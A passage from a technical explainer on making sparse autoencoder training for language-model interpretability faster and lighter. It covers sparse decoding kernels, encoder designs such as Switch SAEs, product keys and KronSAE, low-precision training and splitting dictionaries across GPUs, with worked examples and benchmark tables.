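The weight gradients take longer than the other sparse products because each one fills an array as large as the weight matrix, which takes up 17 GB in 32-bit numbers. At least half of that array is zeros, since 524,288 activations can use at most half of the 1,048,576 latents. A program could skip the rows for unused latents, but standard Adam would still update every weight from its running averages.

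The sparse step is 4 times faster than the dense step without the optimizer, but only 2.6 times faster with it. The optimizer, Adam, takes longer than the encoder. At OpenAI's batch size of 131,072, the whole sparse step would be about 4.4 times faster than the dense one, because the optimizer update and the writing of the gradients would be spread over more tokens.

AuxK can also take more time than its operation count suggests. With 512 dead latents per token, it uses eight times as many latents as the main reconstruction in the example. Each of its four sparse products could therefore take up to 11 milliseconds, which would add about a quarter to the time of the sparse step. OpenAI's estimate of 10% is more plausible for wider dictionaries, where the encoder takes longer. By the same break-even rule, copying the dead latents' weights into a small matrix and multiplying densely would be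 faster when fewer than about 170,000 latents are dead, or 16% of the example dictionary.

### When the number of active latents varies

For BatchTopK, JumpReLU and ReLU, the list also has to include where each token's entries begin. The standard format, compressed sparse row (CSR), stores all the values in one array, their indices in a second, and each token's starting position in a third. If three tokens have 2, 0 and 3 active latents, the third array is 0, 2, 2, 5, where the last number is the total number of active latents.

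With JumpReLU and ReLU, the program has to wait for this total or reserve room for a generous worst case, as in the L1 design. Waiting, called exact allocation, is slow because the GPU counts the active latents, and the CPU, which allocates the memory, cannot issue more work until it has the total. Fixed allocation avoids the wait by reserving the same number of slots, such as 512, for every token, but some tokens may have more active latents than slots.

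A kernel with fixed allocation may drop the latents that don't fit and return a wrong reconstruction without any error message. The dropped latents may not be the weakest, because parallel threads fill the slots in no particular order. Checking for overflow prevents this, but it makes the CPU wait again. The slots take little memory, so it's better to set a generous limit. Even 4,096 slots per token would take only about 200 MB in the example, compared with 16 GiB for the dense layer.

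One set of open-source kernels for JumpReLU decoding offers all of these options. Its developer timed them on an Nvidia RTX 4090 with 32 tokens, 65,536 latents, activations of length 768 and 64 active latents per token. The times include the conversion from the dense hidden layer to the sparse format:

| Method | Time, ms | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Dense multiplication | 0.288 | 1.0× |
| PyTorch's own sparse routines | 0.210 | 1.4× |
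| Exact allocation | 0.151 | 1.9× |
| Fixed allocation with overflow check | 0.115 | 2.5× |
| Fixed allocation without check | 0.041 | 7.0× |

The decoding kernel alone took about 0.02 milliseconds and was 12.8 times faster than the dense multiplication. With exact allocation, conversion took roughly 85% of the time.

Conversion would also take most of the time in the large training example. Reading the 16 GiB hidden layer once takes 5.7 milliseconds on the hypothetical accelerator, and exact allocation reads it twice, first to count the active latents and then to copy them. Decoding from the finished list takes only 1.4 milliseconds. A much better design would have the encoder write the list directly and never store the dense layer.

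In the same benchmark, the gain from decoding alone depended strongly on L0:

| Active latents per token | Directions fetched, relative to dictionary size | Speed-up of the decoding kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.8% | 25.5× |
| 64 | 3% | 12.8× |
| 256 | 12.5% | 5.0× |
| 1,024 | 50% | 1.7× |
| 4,096 | 200% | 0.6× |

With only 32 tokens, the dense multiplication spends most of its time on a single read of the decoder from memory. The sparse kernel is faster as long as it reads less data than the full decoder contains. At L0 = 4,096, it fetches twice as many directions as the dictionary contains, so it is slower. With 256 tokens instead of 32, its speedup at L0 = 64 fell from 12.8 to 7.7 times. Training batches contain thousands of tokens, so the earlier formula is a better guide for them than these figures.

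### Formats with a dense fallback

*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026), a study from Sakana AI and Nvidia, addresses both the conversion and the overflow. It uses language models whose feed-forward layers are trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty, so the number of active neurons varies unpredictably, as the number of active latents does in an L1-trained SAE.

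Their starting point is ELLPACK, an older format that gives every token as many slots as the token with the most active units needs. This wastes a lot of memory when the number of active units varies between tokens. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, an average of fewer than 30 hidden units were active per token, but the maximum within a layer was often over ten times the layer's mean. ELLPACK is also awkward to build. A GPU computes a large matrix product in small rectangular tiles on separate processors, so no processor has all of a token's values. Packing them takes either a second kernel or slow coordination between processors.

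The team's format, TwELL (tile-wise ELLPACK), packs each tile separately. When a processor finishes a tile, it writes out only the nonzero values, their indices and a count for each row. This happens inside the multiplication kernel, before the results reach main memory.

For training, a further step converts TwELL to a hybrid format. Tokens with few active units go into an ELLPACK table with a small, fixed number of slots. The others go into a dense backup matrix, which the ordinary matrix units process. A token with unusually many active units therefore takes longer to process but loses no values. According to Sakana AI's own summary, 99% of tokens go into the ELLPACK table.

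On a machine with eight H100 PCIe GPUs, the kernels made the forward pass of a 2-billion-parameter model 20.5% faster and its training 21.9% faster. The sparse model trained with a larger batch on each GPU, which may explain part of the training speedup. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained 1.5% slower than its dense counterpart. These gains are small compared with those of sparse SAE decoders, partly because the feed-forward layers are less sparse. They have 5,632 hidden units with about 30 active, so n/k is under 200, compared with 16,384 in the example SAE. The speedups are also measured over the whole language model, including the attention layers, which stay dense.

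The format should suit JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs because each tile can determine its own active latents, though Cetin and colleagues did not test SAEs. If a tile covers 256 latents and has eight slots per token, the example's encoder would write 1.6 GB per batch instead of 16 GiB, and a second kernel could quickly reduce that to the 3 MB of values and indices needed. The format would not save memory at the start of L1 training, when about half of the latents are active and nearly every token would go into the dense backup.

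### From a fast decoder to a faster step

A forward pass has one encoder product and one decoder product of the same size. If the encoder stays dense, speeding up the decoder can at most halve the total time. This limit provides an easy check on some published speed-ups.

The JumpReLU kernels' developer also reports "end-to-end" speed-ups of 5.7 to 22.6 times on five released SAEs, without the overflow check. The test replaced only the decoder's multiplication, and the decoder would have to account for 96% of the original time for the whole forward pass to become 22.6 times faster. The figures therefore almost certainly describe the decoder step alone, in which case the whole pass would be less than twice as fast.

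*Flash-SAE* (2026), another set of open-source kernels, made the decoder 13.6 times faster on an RTX 4070 but the full forward pass only 1.78 times faster, according to its author. The test used 1,024 tokens, activations of length 4,096, 65,536 latents and k = 64. The speedups are consistent with the encoder and decoder each taking about half of the original time, in which case speeding up only the decoder by 13.6 times would make the pass 1.86 times faster. Over 90% of the remaining time would then go to the encoder and other work outside the decoder.

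The best timings of complete training steps come from a related kind of network. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts the output of an MLP from its input, and in a cross-layer transcoder each latent can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers as well. The decoder is therefore much larger than the encoder, and sparse decoding should help more than in an SAE. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained such networks at ByteDance on all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. They timed three decoders that compute the same result, using 128 GPUs, batches of 8,192 tokens and an average of 10 active latents per layer:

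| Decoder | Step time, s | Speed-up over the original program |
|---|---|---|
| Original program, dense | 1.025 | 1.0× |
| Dense, with the decoder split differently across GPUs | 0.552 | 1.9× |
| Fetching into a temporary array | 0.436 | 2.4× |
| Fused embedding_bag kernel | 0.355 | 2.9× |

The team reports a speed-up of 2.9 times, but much of it comes from splitting the decoder differently, which a later section covers. Switching from dense to sparse decoding accounts for a factor of 1.55 (0.552 to 0.355 seconds), although by the team's formulas sparse decoding needs about 56 times fewer operations at 32,768 latents per layer. Fusing the kernel saved 0.08 seconds compared with the version that stores the fetched directions.

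Zhuo and colleagues chose a fixed number of active latents per token partly to simplify these kernels. They contrast this with a JumpReLU program that monitors L0 during training and switches from dense to sparse decoding once L0 has fallen far enough. Their own code still switches to dense multiplication for any layer where the share of active latents exceeds a chosen limit.

### HierarchicalTopK: one SAE for many values of k

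Sparse kernels can also make a more demanding training loss affordable. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, go further than Multi-TopK and train a single SAE to reconstruct well at every level of sparsity up to a maximum K. Their method, HierarchicalTopK, sorts a token's active latents from strongest to weakest. If x̂_j is the reconstruction from the strongest j latents, the loss is

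(1/K) Σ_j ‖x − x̂_j‖²

with j running from 1 to K. In the six-latent example, latent 1 alone gives (4, 0, 0), which has a squared error of 11. Adding latent 3 gives (4, 0, 3), with a squared error of 2. The loss for K = 2 is the average, 6.5. An ordinary TopK loss would count only the 2, so it would put no pressure on latent 1 to work well by itself.

The running total in a sparse decoder already passes through all of these reconstructions, so the only extra work in the forward pass is computing the squared error after each addition. The difficulty is memory, because a simple program stores all K reconstructions of every token to compute the gradients later. The team's fused kernels add up the errors as they go and never store the intermediate reconstructions.

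The conference paper gives times per training step for 65,536 latents and activations of length 2,304:

| Implementation | K = 32, ms | K = 64, ms | K = 128, ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, compiled PyTorch | 8.79 | 11.75 | 18.88 |
| TopK, OpenAI's kernels | 7.05 | 8.90 | 11.79 |
| TopK, kernel adapted from Meta's code | 5.58 | 6.34 | 7.96 |
| HierarchicalTopK, compiled PyTorch | 12.82 | 23.38 | 43.85 |
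| HierarchicalTopK, fused | 6.70 | 7.99 | 10.61 |

At K = 128, fusion makes HierarchicalTopK about four times faster and cuts its peak memory from 19.8 GiB to 2.9 GiB. The fused version is faster than TopK with OpenAI's kernels, which supports the paper's claim that it is faster than the original TopK loss, but it takes a third longer than the best TopK kernel in the table.

The gap looked smaller in an earlier version of the paper by Balagansky and colleagues, which reported 10.05 milliseconds for HierarchicalTopK, 10.48 for OpenAI's TopK and 9.92 for a TopK kernel that also fused the loss. But that test used batches of only 64 tokens. Fetching 128 directions for each of the 64 tokens takes about 0.02 milliseconds in total on an H100, so nearly all of the measured time must have gone to other work.

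The newer table can also be used to estimate how much of the step time doesn't depend on the decoding kernel. With the fastest TopK kernel, each additional active latent adds about 0.025 milliseconds per step. Extrapolating to zero active latents leaves about 4.8 milliseconds for the encoder and everything else, which is 60% of the step time at K = 128.

A HierarchicalTopK run can still save a lot of compute if it replaces several TopK runs. Training separate TopK SAEs at k = 32, 64 and 128 with the fastest kernel takes 19.9 milliseconds per batch in total, while one HierarchicalTopK run takes 10.6 milliseconds.

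On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the single SAE matched or beat separately trained TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs in reconstruction at all three levels. With only its strongest latent, it explained about 46% of the variance, compared with 35% for a TopK SAE trained at k = 128. Its automated interpretability scores were almost the same at 128 active latents as at 32, whereas those for TopK and BatchTopK were lower at 128. On Qwen2.5-7B, the single SAE did as well as the others up to 64 active latents but worse at 128.

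The team also tried computing the error only after every eighth latent, with no visible effect on accuracy. The fused kernels are available in *flex-sae*, an open-source package from T-Tech, where most of the team works.

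## Reducing the cost of the encoder

Sparse kernels leave the encoder's forward product dense, because the encoder must score every latent before TopK can choose the largest. In the worked example, this product takes 70 of the 168 milliseconds in a training step. At OpenAI's batch size of 131,072 tokens, it would take about 1.1 seconds of a step lasting about 1.3 seconds.

Several designs avoid computing every score separately by restricting how latents are scored or which latents can be active together. The question for each design is how much this restriction reduces accuracy.

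### Switch SAEs: scoring one part of the dictionary

Mudide and colleagues borrowed their approach from mixture-of-experts language models, in which each token passes through only one or a few of many parallel subnetworks. A Switch SAE divides its n latents among N smaller TopK SAEs, called experts. A small linear layer, the router, computes a probability for each expert:

p(x) = softmax(W_router(x − b_router))

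Softmax turns N scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The token goes only to the expert i with the highest probability, and the reconstruction is

x̂ = pᵢ(x) · W_dec,i TopK(W_enc,i(x − b_pre)) + b_pre

The factor pᵢ(x) makes the router trainable. Picking the most probable expert is a discrete choice with no useful gradient, but the reconstruction varies smoothly with pᵢ(x), so backpropagation can adjust the router through it. If pᵢ(x) is 0.8, the expert learns to produce an output 1.25 times as large to compensate.

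Without a further term, the router could send nearly all tokens to a few experts and leave the others untrained. The loss therefore includes a load-balancing term,

α · N Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of the batch's tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. Mudide and colleagues set α to 3. With perfectly even use, the sum times N equals 1. If one of two experts gets 75% of the tokens and an average probability of 0.7, it is 2 × (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3) = 1.2. The shares fᵢ are counts and have no gradient, but the gradient with respect to each Pᵢ is proportional to fᵢ, so training lowers the probability of the busier expert more strongly.

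The router and the chosen expert's encoder together take

2BdN + 2Bdn/N

operations. With 64 experts, each has 16,384 latents, and the example's encoder product shrinks from 70 trillion operations to 1.1 trillion. The router adds only 4 billion. The hidden layer also shrinks by a factor of 64, from 16 GiB to 256 MiB, and TopK has to search far fewer values. By this formula the cheapest choice would be √n = 1,024 experts, but each would then see only eight tokens per batch.

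The time falls less than the operation count because the accelerator still has to read all the experts' weights. With 128 tokens per expert, it does only about 128 operations for each byte it reads. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed, and the product takes about 3 milliseconds instead of the 1.1 the arithmetic alone would need. The weights, gradients and optimizer averages still take up 128 GiB of memory, but a program can place the experts on separate devices.

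Mudide and colleagues compared Switch SAEs with 8 and 64 experts to ordinary TopK SAEs at k = 32. For a given amount of training compute, the Switch SAEs reconstructed activations better. At convergence, however, they needed more latents, and therefore more memory, than a TopK SAE to reach the same error. The results were weaker on MLP and attention outputs than on the residual stream.

### Why experts learn the same features

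The extra latents are needed because features do not divide neatly into groups that never occur together. Suppose one expert handles legal text and another handles recipes. Either kind of text can be in French, and each token can use only one expert's latents, so both experts need a latent for French.

Mudide and colleagues measured this duplication by computing the cosine similarity between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbor in the dictionary. Duplication rose with the number of experts and fell as L0 rose. They estimate that strict duplicates reduce the capacity of a Switch SAE by up to 10%. Looser overlap reduces it further. In an SAE with 16 experts, some pairs of experts overlapped considerably, while other experts had learned fairly distinct features.

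In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that the original Switch SAE design, with 32 experts and 24,576 latents, did not beat a TopK SAE with only 768 latents, which uses the same compute, on one layer of GPT-2. This contradicts the earlier comparison, though the setup may explain part of the difference. Each expert had 768 latents, only as many as GPT-2's activations have dimensions, and the single-expert runs were unstable in training, so the Switch baseline may have been poorly tuned.

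Scale SAE sends each token to two or more experts and selects the k largest pre-activations across all of them. Features in different experts can then be active together, which removes much of the need to duplicate features across experts. Scale SAE also scales each encoder direction's difference from its expert's average direction by a learned factor, which makes the latents within an expert less alike. At matched compute, its reconstruction error was 37% lower than the next-best design's at L0 = 32 and about 42% lower at L0 = 64 and 128. Most of the gain came from using two experts per token instead of one.

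In the worked example, a second expert would add almost no time to the encoder, because doubling the arithmetic to 2.2 milliseconds still fits within the 3 milliseconds it takes to read the weights. The gain on GPT-2 might not hold for such wide dictionaries, since Xu and colleagues tested a total width 43 times smaller.

A router can also be part of the dictionary. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary TopK SAE as the top level and attaches a small SAE to each of its latents. The program scores these lower latents only if their parent is active, and keeps at most one per parent. A latent for "dog" might have a lower latent for each breed. With 16,384 parents and 64 lower latents each, the dense part of the example would again need 64 times fewer operations.

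This restriction reflects how specific concepts imply general ones, since a text about a corgi is also about a dog. With 16 or 64 lower latents per parent, the hierarchical SAE reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 2B better than TopK SAEs did. Comparisons should account for L0, which can be twice as high because k active parents can add k active lower latents. The lower level also takes more time than its operation count suggests. Each parent has two matrices that project activations into a small subspace and back. If the subspace has eight dimensions, fetching these matrices for every active parent would take about 23 milliseconds per batch in the example.

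### Product keys: a million scores from two short lists

A different approach keeps every latent available to every token but computes the scores from shared parts. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, adapted it from product key memory, a method for searching large memory layers in language models. Two small encoders each produce a list of √n scores. Every latent corresponds to one pair of entries, and its pre-activation is their sum:

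uᵢⱼ = aᵢ + bⱼ

The decoder keeps a separate direction for each of the n latents. In the example, each small encoder has 1,024 rows, so the program computes 2,048 dot products per token instead of 1,048,576. This requires 512 times fewer operations and takes about 0.14 milliseconds.

Adding up every pair would still produce a million sums per token, but finding the largest ones doesn't require this. Take two encoders with four rows each, which together give 16 latents, and let k = 2:

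| | b₁ = 2 | b₂ = 4 | b₃ = −1 | b₄ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ = 5 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| a₂ = 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| a₃ = 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| a₄ = 0 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 3 |

The program runs three small selections and never computes the whole grid:

1. Select the two largest entries of the first list, a₁ = 5 and a₃ = 3.
2. Select the two largest entries of the second list, b₂ = 4 and b₄ = 3.
3. Add up the four combinations, which gives 9, 8, 7 and 6, and select the two largest.

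The active latents are (1, 2) and (1, 4). Their values, 9 and 8, are the two largest in the grid. The result is always exact because a latent that uses an entry outside its list's top k scores no higher than the k latents that combine each of those top k entries with the same entry from the other list.

With k = 64, the last step has 64 × 64 = 4,096 candidate pairs. *Sparse Delta Memory* (2026), which applies the same search to the memory of recurrent language models, shows that most of them are unnecessary too. If both short lists are in descending order, the pair at positions r and s scores no higher than the rs − 1 other pairs at the same or earlier positions. The search therefore needs to consider only pairs with rs ≤ k, which leaves 280 pairs for k = 64. In the small example, this condition rules out the sum of 6 in advance.

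Product keys also avoid most of the work of selecting the k largest scores, which can take longer than the matrix multiplication in an ordinary TopK encoder. They reduce the stored scores from 16 GiB to about 34 MB per batch.

However, the scores are no longer independent. In any rectangle of the grid, the two pairs of opposite corners have equal sums, such as 9 + 6 = 8 + 7. If latents (1, 2) and (3, 4) are both active, at least one of (1, 4) and (3, 2) must score at least as high as the weaker of them, so barring ties it is active too, whatever the weights. EleutherAI acknowledges that the design can't represent arbitrary combinations of latents.

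In the worked example, the two encoders have only 2,048 directions between them, but activations have 4,096 dimensions. At least half of those dimensions therefore have no effect on any score, and the SAE cannot respond to changes in them. Using several grids would help. For example, 16 grids of 256 by 256 also make 2^20 latents and need 8,192 encoder rows, still 128 times fewer than a standard encoder.

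### EleutherAI's tests on SmolLM 2

EleutherAI tested product keys by training skip transcoders, which add a linear map from input to output, on three layers of the language model SmolLM 2 135M. The number of latents ranged from 32 to 512 times the input dimension for product keys and from 16 to 128 times for the ordinary TopK baselines. Each run used 0.3 billion tokens.

At equal width, the product-key transcoders trained faster than the baselines but reconstructed worse. Adding latents could make up for the worse reconstruction, and up to a certain width, product-key transcoders with four times as many latents as a baseline still trained faster. Beyond that width the advantage reversed, and the widest ones, at 512 times the input dimension, took longer to train than baselines that reconstructed better.

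Part of the slowdown came from memory limits. To fit the wider transcoders on one A40 GPU, the team cut the batch from 32 sequences to 4 at a factor of 256 and to 2 at a factor of 512. The training schedule probably also contributed, because it started with k at four times the input dimension and lowered it over most of the run. Whenever k exceeds √n, each short list goes into the last step whole, so the candidates are the entire dictionary and the method stores as many scores as an ordinary encoder. A run with a small, constant k, or one that scored only the pairs with rs ≤ k, might look better.

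The gains also varied between layers, and EleutherAI was unsure whether product keys were worth using. Its training curves suggested that the product-key transcoders would not catch up with the baselines if trained on more data. Their latents did score slightly higher on automated interpretability, based on 200 latents from each transcoder. Latents that share an encoder row also tended to have similar explanations, so the grid gives a rough grouping of the dictionary without extra work.

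### KronSAE: many small grids

KronSAE uses thousands of small grids in place of one large one. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train Sparse Autoencoders Efficiently by Utilizing Features Correlation*, divide the dictionary into h groups called heads. Each head has m base directions and r extension directions, which yield m × r latents, so n = hmr. The encoder computes a value for each direction and applies ReLU, and then combines every base value p with every extension value q:

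z = √(pq)

The result is zero if either value is zero, so a latent is active only when both parts are active. This function is called mAND, after the logical AND. The square root keeps z proportional to the activation's length. Doubling that length doubles p and q, which quadruples the product pq but only doubles z.

Take a head with two bases, at 4 and 1, and four extensions, at 9, 1, 0 and 4. Its eight latents are

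| | q = 9 | q = 1 | q = 0 | q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| p = 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Six dot products give eight scores, and the usual TopK then selects from the scores of all heads. Compared with an ordinary encoder, the number of dot products falls to

h(m + r) / hmr = 1/m + 1/r

This is 75% for heads with two bases and four extensions, and 37.5% for heads with four bases and eight extensions. The scores within a head depend on each other, as in a product-key grid, but different heads have separate directions. Smaller heads therefore restrict the SAE less but also save less.

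In one trained head, a base direction responded to three unrelated things: the suffix "-like", words for regions and directions, and spiritual concepts. Combining it with one extension gave a latent for spirituality and consciousness, and combining it with another gave a latent for geographical directions. A shared direction can therefore be ambiguous without making the final latents ambiguous, although some combinations in other heads produced meanings that neither part had.

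In the main comparison, KronSAE and TopK SAEs were trained with the same compute on a middle layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B, with dictionaries of 32,768 to 131,072 latents. KronSAE could train on more tokens because each step needs fewer operations. With the compute that a TopK SAE needs for 100 million tokens, KronSAE explained up to 4.3% more variance. Its lead was 0.8% with the compute for 500 million tokens, and the two were about equal with the compute for a billion. KronSAE used 44% to 55% fewer parameters, presumably counting only the encoder, since the decoder stays full-sized.

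KronSAE's shrinking lead suggests that much of its advantage came from the extra data. With four bases and eight extensions, it trains on up to 2.7 times as many tokens, which helps most when the TopK SAE is far from converged. On Pythia 1.4B, however, the lead was wider at the larger budgets. When both designs train on the same number of tokens, KronSAE's explained variance is less than 1% lower, and its encoder uses over 40% fewer operations.

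The configurations that save the most compute are also less accurate. With 65,536 latents and a budget of a billion tokens, explained variance was 84.4% with two bases and four extensions, but 83.5% with four bases and eight extensions. Kurochkin and colleagues warn that choosing these numbers poorly can cancel both the savings and the gain in quality. They also report less feature absorption than in TopK SAEs. Feature absorption occurs when a general latent fails to activate where it should because a more specific latent activates instead.

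KronSAE reduces arithmetic more reliably than memory use. The simplified code in the paper computes all n scores for every token before selecting from them, so in the example it would still write a 16 GiB array. A kernel could avoid this by combining the base and extension values as it searches, but it would have to compute the square roots on the accelerator's slower general-purpose units.

### How much of the step each design removes

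The table extends the worked example to these encoders, assuming sparse kernels for the other products. It excludes the computation for selection and, for KronSAE, for forming the combined scores.

| Encoder | Encoder product, ms | Weights, billions | Whole step, ms | Step with 131,072 tokens, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70 | 8.6 | 168 | 1.3 |
| Switch SAE, 64 experts | 3 | 8.6 | 100 | 0.2 |
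| KronSAE, 4 bases and 8 extensions | 26 | 5.9 | 95 | 0.6 |
| Product keys, one grid | 0.1 | 4.3 | 50 | 0.1 |

With a batch of 8,192 tokens, a training step takes about as long for KronSAE as for the Switch SAE, even though KronSAE's encoder product is almost nine times slower. KronSAE has fewer weights for Adam to update, and that update takes 80 of the Switch SAE's 100 milliseconds. The Switch SAE has the advantage with large batches, because the update then takes a smaller share of the time.

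Designs that restrict the scores more generally save more compute. A single large product-key grid uses by far the least compute, but has the least encouraging results at large widths. KronSAE with small heads stays close to an ordinary SAE in both compute and accuracy. The Switch SAE restricts which latents can be active together instead of restricting their scores, which leads to duplicated latents.

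The encoder can also compute each latent from only part of the activation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) connects each latent to a small random set of activation entries and fixes its other weights at zero. The encoder reuses the decoder's weights. On Qwen2.5 3B, the decoder had seven learned weights per latent instead of 2,048, a 293-fold reduction. The SAE's score for the share of the language model's loss recovered was 84% of an ordinary SAE's. That measure is lenient, as the GPT-4 results showed, so the drop in accuracy may be serious.

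With seven weights per latent, the example's weights and optimizer state would shrink from 128 GiB to about 0.1 GiB. The encoder would not become 585 times faster, though, because gathering scattered entries can't use the hardware units that multiply matrices.

### Saving memory without changing the scores

TopK uses only 64 scores per token, but standard kernels store a million. A program can avoid this by processing the dictionary in blocks of 65,536 latents, keeping each token's 64 highest scores from each block and reusing the memory for the next. Any latent in the overall top 64 is also in the top 64 of its own block, so merging the 16 short lists gives the exact result. In the example, the largest array shrinks from 16 GiB to 1 GiB. Sparse kernels for the backward pass need only the selected latents, so the discarded scores don't have to be recomputed.

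A fused kernel does the same with much smaller pieces that stay on the chip. The encoder in *Flash-SAE* computes the product, selects the top k and returns only their values and indices. *Flash-SAE* describes the encoder gains as modest, and the full forward pass used 25% less memory. That test had little to save, because with 1,024 tokens and 65,536 latents, a 16-bit hidden layer would take 128 MiB, compared with 1 GiB for the weights. The worked example has more to save, because its hidden layer is as large as its 16-bit weights. But fusion does not shorten the 70 milliseconds of arithmetic.

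*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire and published by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the best measurements of a blockwise approach. Its program trains BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and recomputes the widest arrays in blocks of 65,536 latents instead of storing them. It still selects activations across the whole batch and the whole dictionary, so the training objective is the same.

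| Latents | Memory, stored | Memory, recomputed | Time per step, stored | Time per step, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 524,288 | 44.6 GiB | 22.9 GiB | 0.26 s | 0.35 s |
| 786,432 | 66.8 GiB | 34.2 GiB | 0.38 s | 0.51 s |

Memory falls by about half, and steps take 31% to 39% longer. A dense step has six products, so repeating the two forward ones would add a third, which is close to the measured increase.

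With this method, 1,048,576 latents fit on a single H100 alongside the language model, using 56.5 GiB and 0.78 seconds per step. The run lasted only 200 steps, so it shows that an SAE of this size can be trained but not whether it is good. At the chip's peak speed, the large matrix products would take less than 0.25 seconds per step, even with the auxiliary loss. Ordinary code would likewise take longer than the times in the worked example.

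The million-latent run also depended on storing the weights in 16 bits and Adam's running averages in 8 bits, because in full precision the SAE did not fit in memory even with recomputation. Eight-bit averages hardly changed the results on standard tests, but they made the error on unusually large activations 23 times higher than in full precision. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small updates are not always lost, reduced that error to 2.1 times the full-precision level and added about 1.6% to the time per step.

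JumpReLU's learned thresholds were more fragile. With 8-bit averages, the same penalty weight gave an L0 of 70 instead of 17, because rounding erased most of the small updates that should have raised the thresholds. Using full precision for the thresholds alone largely fixed this in a shorter test with one seed.

Lower precision could speed up the encoder's matrix multiplication, since an H100 multiplies 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. chanind-goodfire found that 8-bit multiplication did almost no harm to accuracy but saved no time at this width. A step took 0.84 seconds with 8-bit multiplication and 0.80 seconds with 16-bit.

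## Splitting a wide dictionary across accelerators

The example dictionary needs 128 GiB for its weights, gradients and optimizer averages, but an 80 GB accelerator holds only about 75 GiB. Goodfire fit a million latents on one chip by storing numbers in fewer bits and recomputing large arrays. With 16 million latents of the same length, the weights and optimizer state would take 2 TiB, far too much to fit on one chip even with these savings. The program must then split the dictionary across several devices, which have to exchange data during every training step.

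### Copying the dictionary or dividing it

The simplest way to use several devices is data parallelism. According to NVIDIA's *Parallelisms*, every device keeps a full copy of the network and processes its own share of the batch. Before each update, an all-reduce sums the gradients from all copies and gives every device the result, so the copies stay identical.

This doesn't solve the memory problem, because each device still needs the full 128 GiB. It would also be slow. The gradients contain 2^33 numbers, which take up 32 GiB at 32 bits each. In the usual ring all-reduce, each of R devices sends 2(R − 1)/R times the size of the array, which is 56 GiB for eight devices. Suppose a device can send and receive 4 × 10^11 bytes per second, a round figure in the range of the links between GPUs in one machine. The all-reduce then takes 150 milliseconds. The computation for each device's 1,024 tokens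 takes about 21 milliseconds with sparse kernels, and the Adam update takes another 80. Even with enough memory, the eight devices would take about 250 milliseconds per step, compared with 168 for a single device.

Tensor sharding divides the dictionary instead of the batch. Each of the eight devices holds 131,072 latents, with their encoder and decoder directions, gradients and optimizer averages. These take 16 GiB per device, and the pre-activations take another 2 GiB. Every device receives all the tokens but computes pre-activations only for its own latents.

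### One training step on eight devices

With TopK or any of the other activation functions, a step goes as follows:

1. Every device receives all 8,192 activations and subtracts the pre-bias.
2. Each device multiplies them by its own encoder rows to get the pre-activations of its 131,072 latents.
3. The devices determine which latents are active on each token.
4. Each device scales and adds the decoder directions of its own active latents. This gives a partial reconstruction of length 4,096 for every token.
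5. An all-reduce adds the eight partial reconstructions, and every device adds the pre-bias to the sum.
6. Each device computes the reconstruction error, the gradients for its own latents and the update of its own weights.

Suppose the six-latent SAE from the TopK example is split across three devices, with two latents on each. Latent 1 is on the first device and latent 3 is on the second. The partial reconstructions are (4, 0, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (0, 0, 0), which add up to (4, 0, 3) as before.

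The all-reduce in the fifth step covers B × d = 2^25 numbers, or 64 MiB at 16 bits each, and takes about 0.3 milliseconds. The rest of the training step takes 168/8 = 21 milliseconds, because each device does an eighth of the work, including an eighth of the Adam update.

The backward pass adds almost no communication. In a language model, tensor sharding requires another large all-reduce during the backward pass, because earlier layers need the gradient with respect to their outputs. An SAE's input is fixed data, so only the pre-bias needs such a gradient. Each device can sum its contribution over the batch first, which leaves 4,096 numbers to exchange. Rescaling the decoder directions and counting dead latents need no communication. Gradient clipping, which Gao and colleagues needed to keep their GPT-4 runs stable at higher learning rates, requires each device to share one more number,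 the squared length of its gradient.

AuxK requires more communication because its dead latents are also spread across the devices. The program has to select latents a second time and add up a second set of partial reconstructions.

### What each activation function adds

With an L1 penalty or JumpReLU, the third step needs no communication, because each latent is treated separately. The gradient of a JumpReLU threshold depends on the reconstruction error, but every device has that error after the all-reduce. If the loss includes a target L0, the devices must also sum their counts of active latents, which adds one 32-bit number per token, or 32 KB per batch.

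TopK requires the devices to share scores, because one device's pre-activations aren't enough to determine whether a latent ranks among the top 64 overall. Each device first selects its own 64 largest scores. As in blockwise selection on a single device, the combined lists from all the shards (the parts of the dictionary on the separate devices) always contain the overall top 64. An all-gather then gives every device all the lists, a total of 512 scores per token. Each device finds the 64th largest score and keeps those of its own latents that reach this cutoff. Zhuo and colleagues use this exact method for their cross-layer transcoders. The devices don't have to send indices, because each one already has the indices for its own scores.

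In the six-latent SAE, the three devices would send the scores (4, 1), (3, −1) and (−0.6, −4.6). The second largest of the six scores is 3, so the first device keeps latent 1 and the second device keeps latent 3.

With eight devices, the all-gather is cheap. The 512 scores per token take 8 MiB per batch, and exchanging them takes about 0.02 milliseconds. But the total grows with the number of shards, to R × k scores per token. The reconstruction has d numbers per token, and a ring all-reduce sends each of them about twice. Selection therefore takes more communication than reconstruction once

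Rk > 2d

In the example, this happens above 128 shards.

### OpenAI's capacity factor

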